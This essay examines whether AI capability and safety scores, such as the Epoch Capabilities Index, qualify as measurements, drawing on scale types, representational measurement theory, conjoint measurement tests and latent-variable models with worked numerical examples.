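# Can general AI capability and safety be measured as quantities?

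## What it takes for a number to measure something

Developers, researchers and regulators increasingly describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems with a single number or grade. For example, a new model might score 174 on a capability index or receive a "low" risk rating in a safety assessment. Measurement theory, which grew out of physics and psychology in the late nineteenth century, studies when such scores and ratings count as measurements and what conclusions they support.

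Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and warns that its absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Epoch chose the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A model that scores 174 is therefore 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points that separate those two models. Other indices use other units. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 65. This does not mean it is less than half as good as GPT-5, because the 65 and GPT-5's 150 are on different scales.

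When Anthropic announced its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse, as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. "Similar" compares two models, while "low" has no unit and places one model in a set of ranked categories that somebody had to define. "Low" also suggests that the amount is tolerable, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

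### Models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. The model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, in which a computer works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

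A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The score is often the share of tasks a model gets right. The tasks and the rule can be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest reviews, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

Even well-made benchmarks often have problems with saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Near 100% or 0%, a wide range of abilities produces almost the same score, which is one reason to build an index out of many benchmarks of different difficulty. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Teaching to the test has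 a similar effect even when no test material has leaked. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare it to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, the American college admission test.

### From score to decision

People who cite a benchmark result often fail to distinguish four things, any of which can be flawed even when the others are sound: the observed score, the performance it samples, the construct they take it to measure, and the decision they base on it.

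The observed score is the result of one run under one counting rule, and changing the rule can change the score a lot. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) gives the testing company's results for that model, which often refused tasks that touched on biology or computer security. Vals AI used two other Anthropic models as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, the fallbacks took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) if successes with fallback help counted and 10.69% (28 tasks) if they did not. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same rule change lowered the score only from 85.02% to 79.03%.

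Both figures are correct, but they sample different performances. A system's "performance" here means how it would do across all the tasks of a certain kind under stated conditions. One figure concerns the model alone, and the other concerns the model together with its substitutes. Evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 faced the same choice, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes as one between a "pure" and a "practical" evaluation. The conditions also include time and money. According to O’Shei, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its 65, so that score is little evidence of how the model would perform for a user who needs an answer within a minute.

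A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical ability, as opposed to the score itself. General capability, the supposed overall ability of an AI system across many kinds of task, is a much broader construct. The choice of construct can change how models rank. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Someone who used the general score to choose a model for software engineering would therefore pick the one that scores lower on it.

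Finally, a decision may need information that the score does not contain. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. Hong and colleagues found in October 2026 that the best two averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard in a later round with newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. This result does not refute the index, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well be the most capable models in the sense it is meant to measure. But an employer deciding whether a model can take over a job needs to know whether it is good enough for that job, which its lead over other models does not show.

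### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable to the extent that the same model gets about the same score when someone repeats the run, changes the grader or draws a fresh set of tasks of the same kind. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics benchmark may score 95% on every run, but the score measures memory. Validity does require reliability, because a score that varies at random cannot track any property closely.

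Small shifts in a model's score matter when the differences between models are also small. Lee reports a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart report 166 for the same model on the same index. Epoch fits the index to all its data at once and says that scores may shift slightly as results come in, even for models with no new data of their own. Two points is a minor shift on this scale, but it equals GPT-6 Astra's entire lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's ranking.

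Repeating a measurement cannot show that it is valid, that is, that it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) raises this problem for questionnaires about well-being and quality of life, asking whether they measure what they should or whether researchers should define the construct by whichever questionnaires agree best with one another. Tal doubts that gradually refining the instruments, which worked for physical quantities, can answer this, partly because ethical considerations bear on what such a questionnaire ought to measure.

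### Scale types

Even if a test is reliable and tracks the right property, we still need to know how much of the number carries information. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from a dispute about sensation. A British committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure how loud a sound seems to a listener, and its members could not agree on what measurement was. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that they distinguish kinds of scale instead of looking for one answer. Each kind has its permissible transformations, which are the ways of replacing all the numbers on the scale without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which can be measured equally legitimately in inches or centimetres, so nothing that is true of the lengths themselves can depend on the choice of unit.

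Mineral hardness is the standard example of an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 to 10 according to which can scratch which. Any increasing function of these numbers would work as well. For example, squaring them gives a scale from 1 to 100 that keeps the minerals in the same order, and no scratch test could show that the new numbers are worse. Tal also points out that there is no procedure for combining the hardness of two minerals, so sums and ratios of Mohs numbers don't correspond to anything. This is a limit of the scratch test more than of hardness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale, so a better procedure can raise the scale type.

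Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. The permissible transformations have the form ax + b, with a positive. For example, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30. On the Kelvin scale, the same objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one's temperature is only about 10% higher. Kelvin is a ratio scale because its zero is absolute zero. Its only permissible transformations have the form ax, with a positive, which change the size of the unit but not the zero.

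### The test of meaningfulness

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the scale. A meaningful statement in this technical sense can still be false, and a statement that is true on one scale can be meaningless.

Temperature illustrates the test. If it was 100 °F yesterday and is 110 °F today, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15, so the claim "1.10 times as hot" depends on the scale. Ratios of differences don't. If the readings on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the rises are 19 and 20 degrees, and the first is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius both rises shrink by the same factor, so the ratio is still 0.95. The test applies to whole statements rather than to particular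 operations such as addition. It is meaningful to say that January's mean temperature exceeded February's, even though computing a mean involves addition, but not that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's.

For AI, let models A, B and C score 50, 70 and 100 on some index.

"B is better than A" survives any increasing function, because such a function cannot put 70 below 50. An ordinal scale is enough.

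In these scores, the gain from B to C is 30 points and the gain from A to B is 20, so the first gain is larger. But if only the order of the scores carries information, we could equally use 50, 90 and 100. The gain from B to C would then be 10 and the gain from A to B would be 40, which reverses the comparison. On an interval scale, we can replace every score x only with ax + b, where a is positive. The b cancels when we subtract scores, so the gains become 30a and 20a, and the gain from B to C is still larger.

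Even an interval scale does not support the statement "C is twice as capable as A." Such a scale permits adding 50 to every score, which would change C's score from 100 to 150 and A's from 50 to 100. The ratio stays at two only if the added constant b is zero, so the statement requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no capability at all. Stevens thought psychologists could do without such a zero for intelligence because human beings vary within a range far above it.

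The border between ordinal and interval scales is less sharp than this suggests. The claim about gains strictly requires only a way to tell which of two gaps is larger. With three models, many different sets of numbers would fit that information. Suppes and Zinnes give an example in which two objects are assigned 1 and 1.5, and the third can be assigned any number above 2. With twenty or more objects, and no gaps wildly out of proportion, comparing gaps narrows the possible numbers enough to approximate an interval scale. An index that covers many models could in principle do the same, if there is a way to compare gaps without relying on the index's own scores.

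Narens (1981) observes that anyone who assumes a type of scale for a variable implicitly makes empirical assumptions about that variable. Epoch calls its index linear and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also likens the index to an IQ test. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. He held that averaging such scores is strictly improper but often fruitful, and that the results are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

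### What current claims presuppose

Much of the public argument about AI now depends on more than a ranking of models. If A, B and C are the best models of three successive years, "progress is accelerating" means that the gain from B to C is larger than the gain from A to B. This is true if their scores are 50, 70 and 100 but false if they are 50, 90 and 100, even though the ranking is the same. Epoch interprets changes in the slope of its index as faster or slower progress, which requires each point to represent the same amount of progress across the range being compared. Proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability also require a measure of the distance between model and human, which a ranking doesn't provide.

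Some safety thresholds require only a ranking of models by danger, such as a rule that no company may release a model more dangerous than some reference model. But regulators and developers usually also want to know how far below the threshold a model is, how much a safeguard lowers the risk, and whether that reduction is worth the safeguard's cost. These questions are about amounts, which a ranking doesn't provide.

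There are four main views on what would entitle someone to claim that a number measures something. The representational theory holds that numbers measure an attribute only if the observed relations among the things being measured have the same structure as the numerical relations the scale uses. On the latent-variable view, capability is an unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain test scores, and a statistical model estimates it from those scores. Operationalists hold that a quantity term means the operations used to measure it, so the testing procedure determines what "capability" means. Validity theorists hold that validity is a property of each claim someone draws from a score, and that each claim needs its own evidence.

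## The view that a quantity must be shown to exist before it is measured

A hotel numbers its rooms, but the sum of two room numbers doesn't describe the rooms. We can also add or divide the scores on an AI index. Under the representational theory, anyone who claims that the results describe the models has to show that capability has the structure of a quantity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the question to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked in 1887 under what conditions numbers with units can express relations among real objects. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder took assumptions about the objects as axioms and proved from them that numbers can adequately express those relations. The physicist Norman Campbell developed the approach in 1920, using length and weight as the model cases. In 1971 David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky combined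 this work with the study of scale types in *Foundations of Measurement*, which is still the main statement of the theory.

The theory makes "capability is a quantity" a claim that observations could refute. It also explains where scale types come from.

### Rods laid end to end

When we lay two rods side by side with one pair of ends level, the one that sticks out is longer. We can also join rods end to end to form a new rod and compare it with others. These operations have regularities so familiar that they hardly seem like discoveries. If rod a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Joining a to b gives the same length as joining b to a. If a is longer than b, then a joined to c is longer than b joined to c. And if we join enough copies of a short rod, the result is longer than any given rod.

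These regularities let us make a ruler. We choose a rod, call its length 1 and lay copies of it end to end. If a plank reaches past the seventh copy but not the eighth, its length is between 7 and 8, and we can narrow the range with shorter rods. When we join a 3-unit rod to a 4-unit rod, the result is as long as seven unit rods, so the plus sign in 3 + 4 = 7 stands for joining rods end to end.

To put this formally, let a ≽ b mean that a is at least as long as b, and let a ∘ b be the rod we get by joining them. A structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, gives each rod a number φ such that

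a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

A representation theorem states axioms under which at least one such map exists. For rods, the axioms are precise versions of the regularities above. A uniqueness theorem states how two such maps can differ. For rods, each map is a positive multiple of any other, so length has a ratio scale. After other changes, the number for two joined rods is no longer always the sum of their separate numbers. For example, if rods of lengths 3 and 4 are joined to make a length of 7, squaring the three lengths gives 9, 16 and 49, and adding 10 to each gives 13, 14 and 17. The first two numbers don't add up to the third in either case.

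Fewer observations give a weaker scale. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) gives the example of a person who ranks items by preference. We can give each new item a number above, below or between the numbers of the items already ranked. The numbers preserve only the ranking, so the scale is ordinal. On this theory, we cannot choose the scale type because our observations determine it.

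### Why AI systems do not add

Campbell called a magnitude fundamental if people can measure it by joining objects, without measuring anything else first. The joining need not be spatial. Electrical resistance is fundamental because the resistance of two resistors wired in series is the sum of their separate resistances, whatever their sizes. Similarly, although nobody can lay two AI systems end to end, some other way of combining them might behave like addition.

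One way to combine two models, as one might join two rods, is to give them the same tasks and count every task that at least one of them solves. If A solves 60% and B solves 50%, the pair may solve anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many tasks both solve, so the two scores don't determine the combined score. Joining a rod to an identical rod also doubles its length, but pairing a model that always gives the same answers with an exact copy of itself doesn't raise its score.

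The models could instead work in sequence, one drafting and the other checking. The result would then depend on which model does which job, since a good drafter can be a poor checker. Many copies of a model could also divide a job among themselves. Ten copies may translate ten chapters in the time one copy takes to translate one, but if the job depends on a proof that the model cannot find, ten copies may fail too. The gain from combining models depends on the task, so their capabilities have no single sum.

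In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) contrasts length, which has a well-established axiom of additivity, with attributes such as intelligence, robustness and alignment, where the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them can be weak. Some properties of AI systems are additive. For example, the energy a system uses on two tasks is the sum of what it uses on each, and energy has a ratio scale, but energy use doesn't measure what the system can do.

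Campbell faced the same obstacle with loudness. Nobody had found a way to join two sensations as one joins two rods end to end, so Campbell concluded that psychologists had shown only that sensations can be ordered. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes Campbell's general rule that perfect measurement of a property depends on finding "a physical process of addition" for it. By that rule, we could at most rank AI systems by capability.

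### Measurement without joining

In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that joining is not necessary. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached a similar result in 1960. Luce and Tukey's method, additive conjoint measurement, starts from two factors that jointly produce an effect, such as the temperature and pressure that determine a gas's volume. If the order of the volumes has the right pattern as temperature and pressure vary, one can construct additive scales for both factors without already having a way to measure volume. In the 1964 abstract that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, Luce and Tukey associate joining with ratio scales and their method with interval scales.

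For AI, the two factors could be the model and the task conditions, and the effect could be the success rate. Take three models, A, B and C, and three conditions, X, Y and Z, which differ in how much time or help the model gets. Write (A, X) for A's success rate under X. The hypothesis is that we can give each model a number f and each condition a number g such that

(A, X) ≥ (B, Y) exactly when f(A) + g(X) ≥ f(B) + g(Y),

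and likewise for every other pair of cells in the table. Then f would be a scale of capability and g a scale of how easy the conditions are. The hypothesis uses only the order of the success rates. It does not assume that going from 10% to 20% means as much as going from 80% to 90%.

The hypothesis implies independence. If model A does at least as well as model B under one condition, it must do so under all of them, and if one condition is at least as easy as another for one model, it must be for every model. If A beat B under condition X but lost to B under condition Y, f(A) would have to be both larger and smaller than f(B).

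Independence only gives us a ranking of models and a ranking of conditions. To say anything about amounts, we also need double cancellation: if (A, Y) ≥ (B, X) and (B, Z) ≥ (C, Y), then (A, Z) ≥ (C, X). This too follows from the hypothesis, under which the two premises become

f(A) + g(Y) ≥ f(B) + g(X)
f(B) + g(Z) ≥ f(C) + g(Y).

When we add the two lines, f(B) and g(Y) appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves f(A) + g(Z) ≥ f(C) + g(X), which is the required conclusion.

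### A worked example

Here are some invented success rates.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .10 | .30 | .45 |
| Model B | .28 | .40 | .62 |
| Model C | .50 | .60 | .80 |

The table satisfies independence, because C beats B and B beats A under every condition, and every model does worst under X and best under Z. Both premises of double cancellation hold, since .30 is above .28 and .62 is above .60. The conclusion requires (A, Z) to be at least as high as (C, X), but .45 is below .50, so the table violates double cancellation.

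A under Y beats B under X, so easing the conditions from X to Y outweighs the gap between A and B. B under Z beats C under Y, so easing them from Y to Z outweighs the gap between B and C. Easing them from X to Z should then outweigh the gap between A and C, but A under Z still loses to C under X. This contradiction means that the success rates cannot come from adding an amount of capability to an amount of ease. Converting the percentages to some other scale would not help, because the test uses only their order.

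If C's success rate under X were .43 instead of .50, the table would pass. We could then give A, B and C the values 0, 2 and 6, and X, Y and Z the values 0, 3 and 8. The sums are 0, 3 and 8 for A, 2, 5 and 10 for B, and 6, 9 and 14 for C. They put the nine cells in the same order as the success rates.

The repaired table also lets us compare gaps between models without relying on an index's own scores. C under X (.43) beats B under Y (.40), so the gap between B and C is worth more than easing the conditions from X to Y. That easing is worth more than the gap between A and B, as before. So C is further ahead of B than B is ahead of A, on every additive scale that fits the table. The table doesn't determine how much further, because the values 0, 1 and 102 for the models, with 0, 100 and 201.5 for the conditions, fit just as well as the ones above. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies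 when a finite set of comparisons is enough to fix the scales, apart from the usual choice of zero and unit.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Passing the double cancellation test on a three-by-three table is weak evidence that a quantity exists. Nine different success rates have 42 possible rankings that keep every row and column in order, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, a table with no underlying quantity would pass six times in seven. Larger tables are less likely to pass by chance. A table of five models and five conditions contains 100 three-by-three tables, all of which must pass. It must also satisfy further conditions, such as triple cancellation, which combines three premises instead of two.

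Even a large table cannot prove that capability is a continuous quantity. Luce and Tukey's theorem also assumes solvability, which roughly means that for any two models, some change of conditions would exactly offset the gap between them. And it assumes that no gap is infinitely larger than another. Both assumptions concern infinitely many possible comparisons, so a finite experiment can test some of their consequences but cannot check them directly.

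Even a table that passed every test would not show what the quantity is. If contamination explained the success rates, they might still be perfectly additive, but f would then measure memorisation.

A failed test is not conclusive either, because it rules out only a sum. Rizza describes research from the 1950s on how rats solve problems, in which performance depended on food deprivation, food reward and prior learning. The proposed rule adds a number for deprivation to a number for reward and multiplies the result by a number for learning. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, review generalisations of the theory to other non-additive structures. But a researcher whose data fail the test for a sum cannot establish the quantity just by switching to another rule, because the data must also meet the new rule's conditions.

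### Michell's charge

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometricians, who measure mental attributes, assume that these attributes have quantitative structure instead of testing for it. They write tests, fit statistical models in which ability is already a number, and report the results as measurements. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter on the dispute, cites Michell and others for the view that standard practice may be inadequate to show that psychological attributes are quantitative. The chapter presents conjoint measurement as the stronger foundation on that view.

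According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell holds that numbers are ratios between quantities and that measuring means discovering and estimating those ratios. On this view, if an attribute is not a quantity, there is no ratio to discover, so a test cannot measure it, though the test may still be useful for other purposes.

A good statistical fit does not show that a quantity exists. Fitting an additive model to the first table above by least squares gives A, B and C average success rates of .28, .43 and .63. The model predicts every cell to within 3.4 percentage points and accounts for 99% of the variation. These results would not alert an analyst to a problem, yet no additive scale can reproduce even the order of the nine cells.

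People who evaluate AI often make the same assumption. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a capability as "a theoretical quantity" that nobody can measure directly, so the definition already includes the claim Michell wants tested, that the capability is a quantity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes scales for the demands that tasks make, deliberately designed as ratio scales on which zero means no demand. But the rubrics sort tasks into ordinal levels from 0 to 5, and sorting them this way does not establish that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The paper notes in its defence that researchers usually treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales, which is true, but Michell objects to that very practice.

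Evaluators can also use the assumption in a way that lets no result count against it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that the number of correct answers contains all the information about a model's ability. If so, success on any benchmark question should correlate positively with success on the others, and the method flags questions that break this pattern as possibly faulty. The method is good at finding mistakes. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, report that human experts confirmed that as many as 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid.

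Truong and Koyejo also advise readers to test whether the underlying Rasch model fits the data before trusting total scores. Some psychometricians regard this model as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement. But Truong and Koyejo treat violations of the model as strong evidence of faulty questions, and they describe a filter that removes inconsistent questions until the share of negative correlations falls from about 23% to under 2%. This leaves roughly half of the original questions. Some of the discarded questions are presumably broken, but others may be sound questions on which generally stronger models do worse, which would be evidence against a single quantity. After such filtering, agreement among the remaining questions is not evidence that the quantity exists.

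### Perrier's programme for AI

Perrier wants AI evaluators to state their assumptions in the way the representational theory requires. They would start with a set of AI systems and the relation "at least as capable as" on a given set of tasks. If repeated tests showed that this relation is transitive and consistent, they might be able to prove that an ordinal or interval scale exists. Anyone who reported a measurement would have to declare the systems and observed relations it covers, the numbers it uses, the map from the systems to the numbers, and the transformations of the numbers that leave their meaning unchanged. A company that published a capability index would then have to say whether differences between its scores are meaningful, and what observations support its answer.

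Some properties of an AI system, such as power consumption and running time, already have units and calibrated instruments. Capability and alignment are more like the attributes psychologists study, and Perrier would infer them with statistical models. Perrier also names conjoint measurement as a possible way to construct scales where performance trades off against efficiency.

Perrier expects problems with the relation "at least as capable as". If A is better at programming and B is better at chemistry, neither may be at least as capable as the other on the combined set of tasks. The ordering would then be incomplete, and a single scale of scores would hide this. The ordering could also be non-transitive. A system that continues to learn can also change during measurement.

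The paper outlines a research programme and does not test any axioms. Its approach is less strict than Michell's. Perrier considers purely axiomatic methods too rigid for complex AI systems, adopts the hypothesis that these systems have stable latent attributes, and treats a measurement model's success as evidence that the attribute is real. Michell would require more evidence, because the additive model in the example above succeeds by ordinary standards even though its central assumption is false.

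### Tests on AI results so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of double cancellation on AI benchmark results. Existing tests concern either preferences, where axioms have a longer history, or the weaker condition of independence.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports choice experiments on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models' preferences were generally transitive, and violations occurred only in versions trained for chat or for following instructions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) follows the order that Michell recommends. It first tests whether the models' choices satisfy axioms such as completeness and transitivity, finds that they largely do, and only then estimates how much the models dislike risk. These experiments show that researchers can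 test axioms on AI models before fitting numbers to them, although a preference for one gamble over another is not a capability.

For capability, the closest work is *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark, asked each model every question 20 times, and tested whether the success rate on each question ever fell significantly as they moved up the ranking. If we treat each question as a task condition, this is a test of independence. They repeated the test with three different sets of six models.

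On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues flagged between 4% and 8% of the questions. This is close to what chance alone could produce, since they had set the test to raise a false alarm on about 5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, they flagged between 48% and 58%. On GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark, they flagged about 4% when the models came from one family, Qwen2.5, and 28% when they came from different families. This might mean that related models differ mainly in how much they can do, while unrelated models also differ in what they are good at. But mixing families did not cause a similar increase on MATH.

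Rates near 50% would be hard to reconcile with a single ranking that holds on every question, but some of the anomalies have nothing to do with capability. Hu and colleagues found wrong reference answers and duplicate answer options in flagged questions. Independence might also hold for averages over many questions even if it fails for individual questions, and most indices use averages.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a model's ability and a question's difficulty contribute separately. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each question suits each model, because two models with similar overall scores can do well on different groups of questions. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) assumes no particular curve and checks only whether success on one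 question rises with success on another. Neither method tests whether gaps between models add up.

### Noisy data and unproved measurements

Critics of the axiomatic approach object that the axioms concern exact orderings, while test results are noisy. In the example, the table failed because .45 is below .50. If each figure came from 100 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point shortfall could easily be chance. With enough cells, chance will almost certainly produce some violation even if the underlying success rates are perfectly additive.

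Researchers can test the axioms on noisy data by checking whether underlying rates that satisfy them could plausibly have produced the data. Hu and colleagues did this for a simple ordering when they compared each question's results with the best-fitting success rates that never fall along the ranking. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2025) provides a method that tests the entire hierarchy of cancellation axioms at once, including those beyond double cancellation. Because of the noise, however, a small experiment that finds no violation provides very little evidence that the axioms hold.

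Another objection is that much good science came before any axioms of measurement. People compared lengths for thousands of years before Hölder published his axioms, and physicists built useful thermometers without a proof that temperature is a quantity. If they had waited for that proof, they might never have learned enough about heat to provide it.

This is a good objection to anyone who would forbid AI companies to publish scores until a theorem is available, but the representational theory need not dictate whether axioms or measurements come first. A carpenter who joins two boards and finds that the result has the expected length has evidence that lengths add, even without an axiom system. Rizza argues that critics misunderstand measurement theory when they treat it as rules imposed on scientists from outside. On Rizza's account, its purpose is to encode observations so that others can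 recover them from the code. An evaluator could accept this and still publish an index before a theorem is available, but should tell readers what observations a 10-point difference encodes.

The stronger objection is that a false assumption can be accurate enough to be useful. If an additive model misses each success rate by at most 3.4 points, a company can use it to predict how often an AI model will succeed under familiar conditions. But it can't support the claim that progress is accelerating, because that claim requires comparing gaps, and the comparisons in the first table contradict one another.

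Psychologists have made little use of conjoint measurement since 1964, although Daniel Kahneman and Tversky drew on it for prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Part of the difficulty is that people get tired, remember earlier questions and can answer only a limited number. Evaluators of AI models can start each attempt afresh and run as many as their budget allows. Twenty attempts at each of 500 tasks would give 10,000 attempts per cell, and the standard error of a difference between two cells on those tasks would be at most about 0.7 percentage points. Nine such cells would take 90,000 attempts, enough to distinguish even the 2-point differences in the example's premises from noise.

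## The view that capability is an unobserved trait behind test scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks have no questions in common. On the latent-variable view, this is because each model has some amount of capability that nobody can observe directly but that affects all its scores. Each score is a noisy measure of capability because it also depends on the choice of questions, the test conditions and luck. Researchers choose a formula that relates capability to scores, then find the amounts of capability that best fit the scores they have.

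This needs far less data than conjoint measurement, which requires results for every model under every condition. But the formula assumes from the start that capability is a quantity.

Psychologists use several such formulas. Factor analysis explains the correlations among tests by a small number of shared components. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the student's chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. A student with a modest mark on a hard exam can therefore receive a higher ability estimate than one with a high mark on an easy exam. The standard versions also assume that ability accounts for everything the answers have in common, so among students of equal ability, those who get one question right should be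 no more likely than the rest to get another right.

### A real trait or a useful summary

On the realist reading, the fitted number estimates something that exists whether or not anyone tests for it. The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this requirement, because heat makes mercury expand.

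The more modest reading is that the number summarises the scores, as a consumer price index summarises thousands of prices without causing them.

Test scores can be correlated whether or not a single trait underlies them. Schools with better French results might also have better swimming results because richer schools spend more on both, even though no single ability produces success in the two. Similarly, a company with a large budget can improve its model's coding, mathematics and general knowledge at the same time by separate means.

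Many everyday uses of an index require only that it summarize test scores. A summary is enough to support the claim that one model did better than another across a set of benchmarks. It is also enough to estimate a score that nobody has collected yet, as long as the pattern in the existing scores continues.

Capability can explain test scores only if it is more than a summary of them. If it is just a summary, "GPT-5 solves more coding problems because it is more capable" partly explains the coding scores by themselves. Claims that a capability estimate is wrong also require more than a summary. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which leads its index to overestimate some models' capabilities. An overestimate implies a correct value that differs from the fitted one. If capability is just a summary, an inflated score is only out of line with the model's other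 scores.

The readings also differ over what adding a benchmark does. A realist treats the new results as further evidence about the same quantity, whereas for a non-realist the new benchmark slightly changes what the index summarises.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method on which Epoch built the ECI. Its central formula is

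score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. They affect the score only through the gap between them. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It turns 0 into 50%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. The slope α differs for each benchmark and controls how quickly the score changes as the gap grows.

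The paper gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2.0 and slope 3. GPT-5's capability is 0.65 above the difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.95, and σ(1.95) is about 88%. GPT-4's capability is 0.40 below the difficulty, so the same calculation gives σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index's public scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

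The same example shows how the formula differs from the additive one in conjoint measurement. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. This violates the independence condition, so even a perfect fit would not show that capability and ease of conditions combine by addition. The formula still meets half of this condition, because a more capable model should score higher on every benchmark.

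The ECI uses average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas item response theory usually uses results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, the index cannot distinguish two models that solve the same half of a benchmark's questions from two that solve different halves.

### How overlapping results place models on one scale

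Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. From the scores they had, they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

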